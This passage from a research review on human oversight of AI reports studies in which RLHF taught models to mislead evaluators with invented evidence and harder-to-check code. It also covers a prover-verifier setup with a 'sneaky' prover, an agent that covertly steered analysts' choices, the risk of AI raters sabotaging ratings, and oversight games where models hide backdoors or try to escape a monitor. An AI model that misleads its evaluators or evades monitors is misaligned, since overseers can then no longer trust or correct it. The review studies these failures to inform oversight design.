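Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, rescaling method and human-model pairing, using both people and the model was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using whichever did better alone. The researchers picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, which favours using both. However, an organisation often would not know in advance whether people or the model would do better on a given dataset, so the better of the two is a strict standard for comparison.

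Some pairings produced gains. Over all test items, the best rule for Sonnet and unassisted people scored 68.0%, a small but statistically significant improvement on the 67.0% for Sonnet alone. The ideal selector would have scored 79.1%. But for Gemini and people with subtasks, the best rule scored 66.2%, slightly less than the 66.5% those people scored without routing.

Calibration, which adjusts stated confidence to match actual accuracy, did not solve the problem, because routing needs confidence that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in every answer but is right only 65% of the time. Changing every 90% to 65% makes its confidence perfectly calibrated, but all the answers still have the same confidence, so a router cannot use it to choose which ones to send to a person.

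The available signals were only moderately good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, and Gemini's about 68%. Agreement among the human raters was higher for the right one 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Rescaling made the scores better calibrated on average across all datasets, but they were still off by 14 to 18 percentage points within individual datasets.

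The signals can be even worse on deception. Xu and colleagues tested 39 versions of a confidence signal from GPT-5-mini on three deception datasets, and none separated right from wrong answers much better than chance. On SHADE-Arena, the model was wrong about 40% of the time while highly confident.

A perfect warning that the model is likely to be wrong would not be enough, because the person may be no more accurate. When Sonnet's five answers were divided and a person disagreed with it, the person was right more often on CulturalBench (33 times to 17), but Sonnet was right more often on the reasoning puzzles (17 to 11). Routing worked for fact-checking because people were clearly more accurate than the AI on the claims it was unsure about, but people have that advantage on only some of the datasets here.

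Many useful human corrections also concern errors the model makes consistently. On the unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five in 39 cases that people had got right. The rule that compares confidence kept Sonnet's answer in all 39 because it gave ties to the model. On SafeAgent, Liar's Bench and SHADE-Arena, where corrections matter most for safety, about 59% of the available corrections were missed by both this rule and a router that looked at the content of the question, compared with 3% to 4% on the other five datasets.

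That content-based router used patterns from the earlier experiment. Xu and colleagues had noticed, for instance, that people were good at spotting social manipulation, while the model was better at technical threats. Shi and colleagues wrote such patterns into instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which then assigned each question to people or the AI. The router's two versions averaged 1.1 and 1.2 points below the model alone, differences that could be due to chance. Adding examples to the instructions changed GPT-5.4-mini's assignment of 20 of 54 logic puzzles. It described the same puzzles as mechanical work when it sent them to people and as formal reasoning when it sent them to the AI.

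Reading a model's internal activity might reveal errors that its stated confidence does not reflect. The researchers tested this on Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller model whose internals they could examine. They trained several systems to predict whether the model was right, using its internal states or its finished answers. None consistently beat the better of the person and the model.

Combining assistance with routing brought no clear benefit either. Routing already used the model's answer on 60–70% of items, which removed most of the gain from assistance where the model was right. Where the model was wrong, some of the loss remained. It was 7.2 points for individual raters with candidate answers and a statistically uncertain 1.7 points with subtasks. People with subtasks also reported higher confidence, so the routing rule chose their answers more often.

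### How far the comparisons can be trusted

The researchers collected data for each condition in separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so they describe the differences between conditions as observational. The people who received help may have differed from those who did not. Some groups were also very small, with 11 people providing all the unassisted ratings of the 640 robot tasks and 13 providing those of the bias questions. A few people who misunderstood the instructions could have lowered the unassisted score on the bias questions considerably and made the help look more effective than it was.

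The study cannot show which kind of help is better, because a different model provided each one. The researchers had planned to vary the models but lacked the resources to test both kinds of help with both models. It is also unclear how much the unassisted raters relied on the web. Instructions for the robot tasks prohibited outside help, but the other instructions the researchers checked did not specify whether raters could search.

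The correction rate depends on whose answers count as correct. For Attune, the correct answer is the preference of the person who had the original conversation, but raters saw the two replies without the earlier messages. In one item, raters followed the models in rejecting a reply because it mentioned a film for no apparent reason. The film may have come up earlier in the conversation, so the item cannot show that the raters reasoned badly from the text they saw.

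SHADE-Arena has a similar difficulty. Xu and colleagues, who also used 106 transcripts from it, labelled an agent deceptive only if its hidden task succeeded, so an agent that attempted sabotage and failed would count as innocent. People seemed to rely too much on the model's warning about one transcript, but when Shi and colleagues read it, they saw that the agent had sent out data it should not have. Wrong labels like this make justified trust in the model look like over-reliance.

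Most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on CulturalBench was another false result, caused by a data-processing problem that the researchers later corrected. Their software had discarded answers in unexpected formats, which removed 25.8% of the unassisted ratings but only 0.08% of those with subtasks, because the subtask interface restricted what people could type.

These weaknesses affect the size of the effects more than the basic pattern. People did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong. This held for both methods and both models, and when the researchers looked at individual raters and gave all eight datasets equal weight. But the raters were crowd workers, and nobody has tested whether specialists would keep more of their own corrections when they saw the same help. The researchers have released the code for their rating platform but not the human ratings or routing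 code, so others cannot yet check the figures or try a better selector on the same judgements.

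## Persuasive outputs and the evaluators who accept them

The raters in Shi and colleagues' study were crowd workers, and their ratings had no effect on the models. When developers train a model on ratings, the kinds of wrong answers that evaluators tend to accept can become more common. This happened in a 2024 experiment with small models, although another training method, which also rewarded correctness, made answers easier for people to check. Specialists resist wrong advice somewhat better than other people, but many still follow it.

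### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. Because RLHF rewards predicted human approval, a model can increase its reward by becoming more convincing without becoming more correct. Wen and Zhong also led the program-repair experiment.

The experiment used two tasks with answer keys. For questions about QuALITY stories, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. For competition programming problems, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average). The models had 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than today's.

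The researchers trained two versions of the story model. The reward model for one was trained to imitate human verdicts from Khan and colleagues' research on debate, and the reward model for the other was trained to imitate preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. No large collection of human ratings existed for the programs, so the researchers first studied how students checked them. The students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests that came with each problem.

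Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each story answer, with the story in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own test cases. Neither group knew whether the model had produced an output before or after training, and both earned more for correct judgements.

| | Stories, reward from earlier verdicts | Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
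|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 18.3 points more after |

Training barely increased how often the models' outputs were correct, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first column, the correction rate on those questions fell from 59% to 35%. Out of 500 wrong answers, evaluators would have approved 205 before training and about 326 after. A developer who used their verdicts for another round of training would reward 121 more wrong answers.

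The evaluators' comments indicated how the outputs had changed. In tasks about stories, the model invented evidence or quoted it selectively, and made consistent arguments that contained subtle causal errors. Its programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. Some programs passed every test an evaluator thought of but failed on other inputs.

The programming result follows partly from the design, because giving a model full reward for passing the two easiest tests does little to teach it to pass the rest. Wen and colleagues defend this reward by showing that it correlated with the students' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63), and better than actual correctness did (0.49). The Chatbot Arena result is harder to dismiss, because those preferences came from ordinary users outside the experiment.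 But three minutes is very little time for a QuALITY story, and evaluators with more time might have caught many of the invented quotations.

The researchers also tried to detect the misleading outputs with a classifier applied to the model's internal activity. The same method had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did no better than chance on these outputs. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that training produces unintentionally.

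### Training for answers that people can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, changed what training rewards. They worked at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems and two models from the GPT-4 family, a "prover" that writes solutions and a smaller "verifier" that scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover plays two roles. As a "helpful" prover it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and as a "sneaky" one it should write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Each round of training has two steps:

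1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct, using a balanced mixture of solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives a role at random and learns to get higher rewards in it.

The reward always ranks a solution that fits the prover's role above one that does not, and among solutions that fit, it favours the more convincing. An invented example is a reward of 1 + *v* for a solution that fits the role and 0 for any other, where *v* is the verifier's score between 0 and 1. A helpful prover then gets 1.3 for a correct solution that the verifier scores at 0.3, and 0 for a wrong solution scored at 0.9. If the reward were only the verifier's score, the prover would get 0.9 for the wrong solution and 0.3 for the correct one.

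The prover and verifier are meant to have two properties. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier always accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, if a prover can be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions, the two properties hold exactly when the players are in an equilibrium where the verifier commits to its strategy first, the prover makes the best possible reply, and neither can gain by changing. Real models don't meet the proof's assumptions, and training isn't guaranteed to find such an equilibrium.

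Although the training used only the small verifier, people working under a time limit also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The helpful prover solved more problems than the starting model but fewer than a model trained only for correctness, whose solutions people found hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues call the helpful prover's loss of accuracy relative to the correctness-only model a "legibility tax".

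The sneaky prover's success agrees with Wen and colleagues' findings. In both cases, a model that learned to get wrong answers past a stand-in for human judgement also got better at misleading people. The helpful prover did not, because an answer key ensured that wrong solutions earned no reward. Such keys exist for school maths but not for the cases where oversight is hardest, and Kirchner and colleagues left training without them to future work. People judging grade-school maths are also limited more by time than by lack of knowledge.

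### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

If an evaluator says they cannot judge an item, an organisation can give it to someone else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people with access to AI advice almost stopped saying they didn't know, even though the advice was nearly always wrong.

Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would make something up. Its failure rate is therefore weak evidence about AI advice in general. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered these questions correctly, though all three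 got the hardest one wrong.

In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could ask it. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the second experiment used saved replies. People then declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it. The other three experiments added a financial incentive for half of the participants, who gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically.

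| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| The same, with money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, second test | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| The same, with a reminder of the stakes at each question | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| The same, with a reminder of the stakes at each question | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

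Without money at stake, people with AI answered nearly every question but got only about a third as many right as people without it. Some must have missed questions they would have got right without AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, people were also much more confident with AI, averaging 75.9 out of 100 compared with 29.6 without it.

Having money at stake helped a little, as people asked for advice less often (4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27 in the second test) and more of their answers were right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline to answer, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. Even with money at stake, people with AI declined far less often than those without it.

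When reminded of the stakes in the second test, people with AI answered 16% of questions correctly and about 76% incorrectly. Under the payment rule, that is an average loss of 6 cents per question. People without AI lost about half a cent per question, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Following the advice could have been sensible delegation even though the advice was usually wrong, contrary to what Marcoccia and colleagues argue. Participants could not have known that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. The payment rule rewarded answering whenever the chance of being right was above 50%, so someone who had found chatbots right four times out of five had good reason to answer when a chatbot offered an answer. The experiments show how much damage misplaced trust does, and that people rarely noticed it was misplaced. Whether people would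 stop declining to answer to the same extent when the advice is usually right remains untested.

When a normally reliable assistant fails on an unusual item, the evaluator's most useful answer would be "I don't know", because it would send the item to someone better able to judge it. If assistance both removes those answers and raises evaluators' confidence, the organisation loses two of the signals it could use to find the assistant's errors.

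### Radiologists and other physicians

The film questions can't show whether knowledge protects people from wrong advice, because few people know details such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases from an X-ray, a short description of the patient and diagnostic advice. The advice was correct in six cases and wrong in two, chosen at random for each participant. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the participants were told it came from an AI system and half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

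| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both cases with wrong advice | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Right on both cases with wrong advice | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Average accuracy with wrong advice | about 50% | about 38% |
| Average accuracy with correct advice | about 90% | about 75% |

The last two rows are calculated. The accuracy with wrong advice is derived from the first two rows, assuming that everyone else got one of the two cases right. The accuracy with correct advice is that figure plus the reported difference, 40.1% for radiologists and 37.5% for the others, read as percentage points.

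Radiologists did about 12 points better than the other physicians when the advice was wrong and about 15 points better when it was correct, so expertise helped in both cases but did not make wrong advice less harmful. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how many of the errors the wrong advice caused. Some cases would have been hard anyway, including those with an abnormality behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where physicians often miss it.

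The radiologists were better at recognising bad advice than at rejecting it. They rated wrong advice clearly lower than correct advice, whereas the other physicians rated it only slightly lower. Radiologists also gave lower ratings to advice labelled as coming from AI, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnoses. An organisation that asks its specialists whether they trust an assistant may therefore learn little about how much they rely on it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice led physicians to look for features that fitted it. Confirmation bias may have had a similar effect on the people who researched GPT-4's answers online.

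Physicians normally look at a case themselves before they ask a colleague, but here they saw the advice from the start. Gaube and colleagues propose that showing AI advice only on request might reduce over-reliance. The film experiments offer little support for this. People declined almost as rarely when they had to ask for advice as when it appeared automatically, and they got only slightly more questions right. However, these were separate experiments with different people, and those who had to ask for advice did so on most questions. Specialists might ask less often.

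A follow-up study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), tested whether marking the problem on the X-ray helps. The marks raised the accuracy of physicians who were not radiologists by 5.7%, bringing them level with the radiologists. The radiologists' own improvement of 3.4% was not statistically significant. But all the advice in this experiment was correct. A mark in the wrong place might mislead the same physicians just as effectively, and the paper cites earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on advice even when it was wrong.

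### A flaw in a finished analysis

Radiologists have only one image and one diagnosis to check, but AI agents now produce whole pieces of work in which an error may lie several steps back. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do a data-science task that the company had used in hiring. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. All 20 had 30 minutes with a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and thought aloud as they worked.

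The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. When left to itself, the agent did this in a circular way, which data scientists call label leakage. For example, it might label people as likely to leave if they work late and attend few meetings, then train a model to predict that label from late work and meetings. The model recovers the agent's own rule with an accuracy of 90% or more, but it has learned nothing about who leaves.

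Fifteen participants managed to train a model, and 11 of them produced models with the flaw without noticing it. These 11 were seven of the nine novices and four of the six experts, a difference that could easily be chance in so small a group. The researchers classed participants by their self-rated data-science skills, not by job. Only two people showed that they understood the problem, and both were data scientists.

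Expertise made more difference to how well people understood what they had produced. On questions about how their model worked and what was wrong with it, experts averaged 51% and novices 22%. But three of the eight experts scored zero. Those with low scores had left most of the work to the agent, including one who gave it to three subagents and ran out of time before looking at the result. People who stayed more involved understood more but finished less. Those with high understanding scores completed 30% of the task on average, and those with low scores 76%.

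Two common substitutes for expert review failed. One participant had agents criticise each other's work, and another asked the agent whether it had met all the requirements. Both finished the task, but neither found the circular label. A designer who read everything carefully did no better. She said she "cannot really pick out issues" but would "keep reading", and her analysis scored 38% for validity, below the novices' average of 50%.

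AI explains only part of this. Participants also reviewed a flawed analysis without any AI help. About 70% noticed that it left out people who had not adopted the tool under study, which was clear from the text. Nobody noticed that the text misdescribed a correlation of almost zero, an error they could have found only by comparing the text with the numbers. People seem to check whether an analysis reads sensibly more than whether its claims match its evidence, and a fluent analysis written by a model will usually pass the first check.

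The study also includes a small case in which assisted evaluation worked. A language model proposed scores for the participants' work, and two researchers with data-science expertise checked them. They corrected 15 of the 160 scores, mostly on the item about label leakage, which the model had sometimes overlooked. The researchers knew exactly which flaw to look for and did not have to work on an unfamiliar problem within 30 minutes.

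Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses because 20 people from one company did one task. Applicants originally had several days for it, and experts with more time might have finished and checked their analyses.

### Choices with no single right answer

Many decisions in specialised work have several defensible answers, so no answer key can show that an assistant has misled someone. In October 2026, Anthropic published a trial that measured an agent's influence on such decisions. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 50 analysts experienced in causal inference (using data to work out what causes what) used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advice programme for farms.

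Each analyst made four choices about method before reaching a recommendation, each between two options that a good analyst could defend. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* gives the example of whether to measure productivity as harvest per hectare, which shows how well farms use their land, or harvest per unit of input, which shows how much they get for what they put in. For each choice, the researchers picked an option at random and told the AI agent to favour it, without telling the analyst. The agent had to argue honestly and give way if the evidence went against its option.

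Analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time. The researchers had picked it at random, so without the agent's influence analysts would have chosen it about 50% of the time. This implies that the agent changed about 72% of the choices that would otherwise have gone the other way (36 out of 50). Analysts who had already stated a preference were only a little harder to persuade. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, but in only 6% when it agreed.

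Neither option was wrong, so the 86% does not measure over-reliance. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that following a sound argument does not in itself mean giving up one's judgement. An analyst who sees little difference between two methods loses nothing by taking the agent's suggestion. The researchers had deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, so an ordinary assistant might have less influence.

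The effect still matters if many evaluators use the same assistant, because it then biases all of them in the same direction. If three analysts each independently follow the assistant 86% of the time, their majority vote will follow it about 95% of the time. Anyone who saw them agree might reasonably, but wrongly, take this as evidence that the chosen method was better.

The analysts' own accounts would not have shown the agent's influence. Afterwards, 77% of them used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. Of those who answered the final questionnaire, 52% thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others.

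The agent had less influence on the final recommendation, which depended more on the numerical results. Mediafax reports that 54% of analysts recommended expansion to all farms when the agent favoured it, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. TecnoAndroid reports that the effect on recommendations as a whole was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037) but not in the main analysis, which adjusted for the analysts' characteristics (p = 0.069). Both tests were one-sided, which makes a significant result easier to obtain.

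Another 11 analysts had chosen to work without an agent. Six of them made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used one. The group without an agent took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with one. That group was also less experienced on average, so the trial cannot show how much of the difference was due to the agent.

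## How the experiments compare and how assistance scales with stronger models

The table below puts the main experiments with human participants side by side. A dash means that the study has no such figure.

| Study | Task | Help | People alone | Model alone | People with help | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Exam questions | Chat | 57.2 | 65.6 | 75.4 | 90.0 |
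| Bowman and colleagues | Long texts in five minutes | Chat | 48.6 | 66.9 | 76.8 | 93.5 |
| Recchia and colleagues | Law, surgery, Lojban | Chat | 55 | 75 | 71 | – |
| Recchia and colleagues | The same fields | Model's answer, then online research | 73 | 75 | 74 | – |
| Saunders and colleagues | Flaws planted in summaries | Critiques | 27 | – | 45 | – |
| Wen and colleagues | Repairing programs | Program divided into parts | 30.0 | 0 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
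| Michael and colleagues | Stories the judge cannot read | Debate (GPT-4) | – | – | 78 | 92.5 |
| Khan and colleagues | Stories the judge cannot read | Debate | 60 | – | 88 | 89 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2 | – | 70.1 | – |
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known technologies | Debate | 41.3 | – | 57.6 | – |
| Si and colleagues | Claims based on Wikipedia | Retrieved paragraphs | 59 | 78 | 73 | – |
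| Si and colleagues | Claims based on Wikipedia | Verdict and explanation | 59 | 78 | 74 | – |
| Jain and colleagues | Sentences the AI was unsure about | Search results and quotations | 67–69 | 60.5 | 73.3 | – |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Statements based on Wikipedia | The AI's probability | 68.9 | 73.3 | 72.3 | – |
| Xu and colleagues | Questions the model was unsure about | Two candidate answers | 28.4 | 37.7 | 38.3 | – |
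| Shi and colleagues | Eight safety tasks | Candidate answers | 62.5 | 65.3 | 61.7 | – |
| Shi and colleagues | Eight safety tasks | Subtasks | 62.5 | 63.4 | 64.5 | – |

Most figures are the percentage of items answered correctly. The figures for the summaries are the percentage of planted flaws that people found, and those for the programs are the percentage that passed every test after repair. The tasks differ too much to compare figures within a column. GPT-4 scores zero on the programs because the researchers picked ones it had got wrong. The 73% for people doing online research without the model comes from a separate group of ten. Jain and colleagues report 69.3% alongside their chart for unassisted people on the low-confidence sentences, but their separate figures for cases where the AI's rating was right and where it was wrong imply about 67%.

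People did better with help than without it in most rows, but they seldom beat the model. Twelve rows have a figure for the model alone, and people with help clearly beat it in only four: the two chat experiments from 2022, the program repairs and the low-confidence sentences. They led by roughly a point or less in two more.

In each of those four rows, people had some advantage over the model. On the exam questions it was probably their own knowledge, which the answer-or-defer strategy can exploit. On the long texts they could look up what the assistant told them, and on the programs they could submit a repair and see whether it passed. On the low-confidence sentences they were more accurate than the AI even without help. The researchers had picked those sentences and the faulty programs because the model did badly on them, so neither result applies to all of the model's work. When Recchia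 and colleagues chose questions to which people rarely knew the answer, their lead over the model disappeared.

Assistance seems to work better when people can check it. With a searchable quotation or a test result, they can resolve a question without much expertise. Access to sources is not enough, though. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had 20 minutes and the whole web for each question but still did no better than the model, because people who don't know a field often can't tell which source answers the question.

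The effect of showing a verdict is better established, because two of the studies varied it while keeping the task the same. A verdict makes people's answers more like the model's, but most of this effect doesn't appear in overall accuracy. Si and colleagues' participants scored almost the same with paragraphs as with a verdict and explanation, but they corrected far fewer of the model's errors when they saw the verdict. Whether a verdict helps depends on how often the model is right and how much the person could have added.

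### When a person improves on the model

Someone who can overrule a model corrects some of its errors and spoils some of its right answers. Subtracting the model's accuracy, *p*, from the accuracy of the two together, *p*·*r* + (1 − *p*)·*c*, gives the gain over the model alone, which is positive only if:

(1 − *p*)·*c* > *p*·(1 − *r*)

The left side is the share of all items on which the person corrects the model, and the right side is the share on which the person spoils a right answer. Dividing by *p* gives the largest share of the model's right answers that a person can spoil before the review does harm:

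1 − *r* < *c*·(1 − *p*)/*p*

This limit shrinks quickly as the model improves. The next table assumes that the person corrects 30% of the model's errors, whatever the model's accuracy.

| Model's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 items | Errors corrected | Right answers the person may spoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 120 | 20% |
| 75% | 250 | 75 | 10% |
| 90% | 100 | 30 | 3.3% |
| 95% | 50 | 15 | 1.6% |
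| 99% | 10 | 3 | 0.3% |

Even a person who corrected every error of a 95% accurate model could spoil no more than about 5.3% of its right answers.

The same condition gives a break-even accuracy for each kind of help. Solving for *p* shows that people improve on the model only while its accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + 1 − *r*). Several of the experiments report enough to work this out:

| Study and help | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Model's accuracy | Break-even accuracy |
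|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, chat | 37.5% | 17.8% | 75% | 68% |
| Si and colleagues, paragraphs | 54% | 21% | 78% | 72% |
| Si and colleagues, verdict and explanation | 35% | 13% | 78% | 73% |
| Jain and colleagues, quotations | 64% | 20.7% | 60.5% | 76% |
| Shi and colleagues, candidate answers | 20.6% | 16.5% | 65.3% | 56% |
| Shi and colleagues, subtasks | 21.8% | 10.8% | 63.4% | 67% |

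If these rates stayed the same, none of these kinds of help would let people improve on a model that is right more than about 76% of the time.

The rates would almost certainly change with a better model, though. People who saw it succeed would probably trust it more and spoil fewer right answers. They would probably also correct a smaller share of its errors, because the remaining errors would be harder to spot and because trust makes people look less closely. It isn't clear which effect would be larger. But the lowest spoiling rate in the table is 10.8%, and to improve on a 95% accurate model, people would have to cut that rate to about a seventh while correcting a larger share of the model's errors than they did. Assistance would have to make people both trust the model more and judge its answers better, and no experiment here has shown that at anything like this level.

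### What follows for routine checking

An organisation that has a person check every output of a strong model and treats that person's verdict as final will probably get less accurate results than if it had used the model alone. This limits how to use human checks, but it isn't a reason to give them up.

One option is to route only some items to people, as in the fact-checking experiments, because the condition applies to any subset of items, using the model's accuracy on that subset. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, people with quotations corrected the AI on 25.3% and spoiled a correct answer on 12.5%, a gain of nearly 13 points. Another option is to require a second person to confirm the reviewer's objections. That would reduce spoiled answers, but it would also lose some corrections if the second person did not recognise the error.

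The condition also counts every mistake equally, which is wrong when a missed error does far more damage than a false alarm. If missing an error costs *L* times as much as rejecting a good output, review pays, before counting the reviewer's time, when:

*L*·(1 − *p*)·*c* > *p*·(1 − *r*)

Suppose an AI agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A reviewer who blocks 30% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones would block 30 harmful actions and 495 harmless ones. The share of correct decisions would fall from 99%, if every action were allowed, to about 94%. The review would still be worthwhile if a harmful action does more than 16.5 times as much damage as a needless block.

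The reviewer's time can change whether the review is worthwhile. Suppose a needless block wastes 10 minutes, a harmful action takes eight hours to undo, and each review takes one minute. The reviewer then saves 14,400 minutes of repairs, but needless blocks take up 4,950 minutes and reviewing takes 10,000, for a net loss of 550 minutes. If a harmful action takes 40 hours to undo, the saving rises to 72,000 minutes and the review is clearly worthwhile. But the other 70 harmful actions still go through, so this kind of check can't be the only safeguard against something catastrophic.

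Jain and colleagues give further reasons to keep people involved even when AI raters are more accurate. Human preferences define the right answer to questions about what people want. Humans and AI systems may also have different weaknesses, which would make it harder for a model in training to exploit both. An AI rater might also sabotage the rating process, in which case it would be less accurate in use than in tests. That risk is a reason to have people review a random sample of outputs even if they don't improve accuracy on average. If the reviewers can recognise the errors, the sample can show whether the model's real accuracy is close to what the developer believes.

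### GPQA and the closing sandwich

A sandwiching experiment needs experts who are better than the model, but models can quickly overtake experts, as GPQA shows. GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a web search.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts who could search the web got 34% of questions right, though they spent over 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing would have given 25%. Experts who held or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after discounting problems they identified in hindsight. GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, scored 39% when the benchmark came out.

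By September 2026 the best models scored well above the experts on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 96.0% for that model, 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 93.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a top result of 95.45%, and the evaluation company has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores have saturated.

The recent scores are for a subset called GPQA Diamond, so they are not directly comparable with the human figures. Diamond consists of the 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most non-experts answered wrongly. This selection lowers the non-experts' score relative to the full set and gives the two experts a perfect score. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page gives a 69.7% expert baseline for Diamond and credits it to the original paper. If both experts had to answer a question correctly for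 it to be included, that figure can't be their score. A model at 96% is still so far above every expert average that the choice of baseline hardly affects the conclusion.

How researchers run a model also matters. In the UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 tests, Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9% in a 70-minute run, and GPT-5.1 scored 65.2% in a run of about two minutes. If the fast run allowed little reasoning, as seems likely, the settings could determine whether people outperform "the model alone".

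At 96% accuracy, GPT-6 Astra gets about eight of the 198 questions wrong. A non-expert who corrected 30% of those errors would fix two or three, but would cancel that gain by changing three of the 190 right answers to wrong ones. Researchers can still use the answer key to determine who was right, even though most experts can't tell, but eight errors are far too few to measure a correction rate. Estimating a true rate of 30% to within about 10 points either way would take about 80 errors, or roughly 2,000 questions of similar difficulty. Some of the eight may also be mistakes in the key, since the labels were often wrong when GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with them on Wikipedia statements.

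### Weak models overseeing strong ones

Researchers can't recruit people to oversee models that don't exist yet, but they can vary the gap between an overseer and its opponent by using models for both. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had a "Guard" that tries to keep control play against a "Houdini" that tries to evade it, in four games:

- Mafia: five villagers, the Guards, try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
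- Debate: a judge, the Guard, chooses between two debaters, who are both Houdinis.
- Backdoor Code: Houdini hides a malicious function in a program, and the Guard inspects the code.
- Wargames: Houdini plays an AI system trying to escape from a company, the Guard plays its monitor, and a third model decides what happens.

The researchers rated each model in each role. A model's rating predicts its chance of winning by the same formula as Khan and colleagues' debate ratings. They compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena scores. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until it was capable enough to play, then rise linearly with general ability, and level off once it played as well as the game allows. A simple counting game followed this pattern, and the researchers fitted simplified versions of the pattern to the four oversight games.

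With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance that oversight succeeds is 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These chances fall further as the gap widens. A judge who picked a debater at random would be right 50% of the time, so even the Debate result is barely better than guessing.

These figures already include a proposed remedy, nested oversight, in which a trusted model helps to align a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but all the steps have to succeed. Suppose the final model is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability and has a 300-point advantage over it in the game, and that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability in both roles. With one step, the overseer wins with a probability of about 15%. With two, the overseer's disadvantage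 at each step falls to 50 points and its chance of winning rises to about 43%, so the chance of winning both is 18%. With three, the overseer has a slight advantage at each step and wins with a probability of 55%, but the chance of winning all three is only 16%. Two steps are best here, but they improve on one by only about three percentage points. Nesting helps much more in games that favour the overseer when both sides are equally capable.

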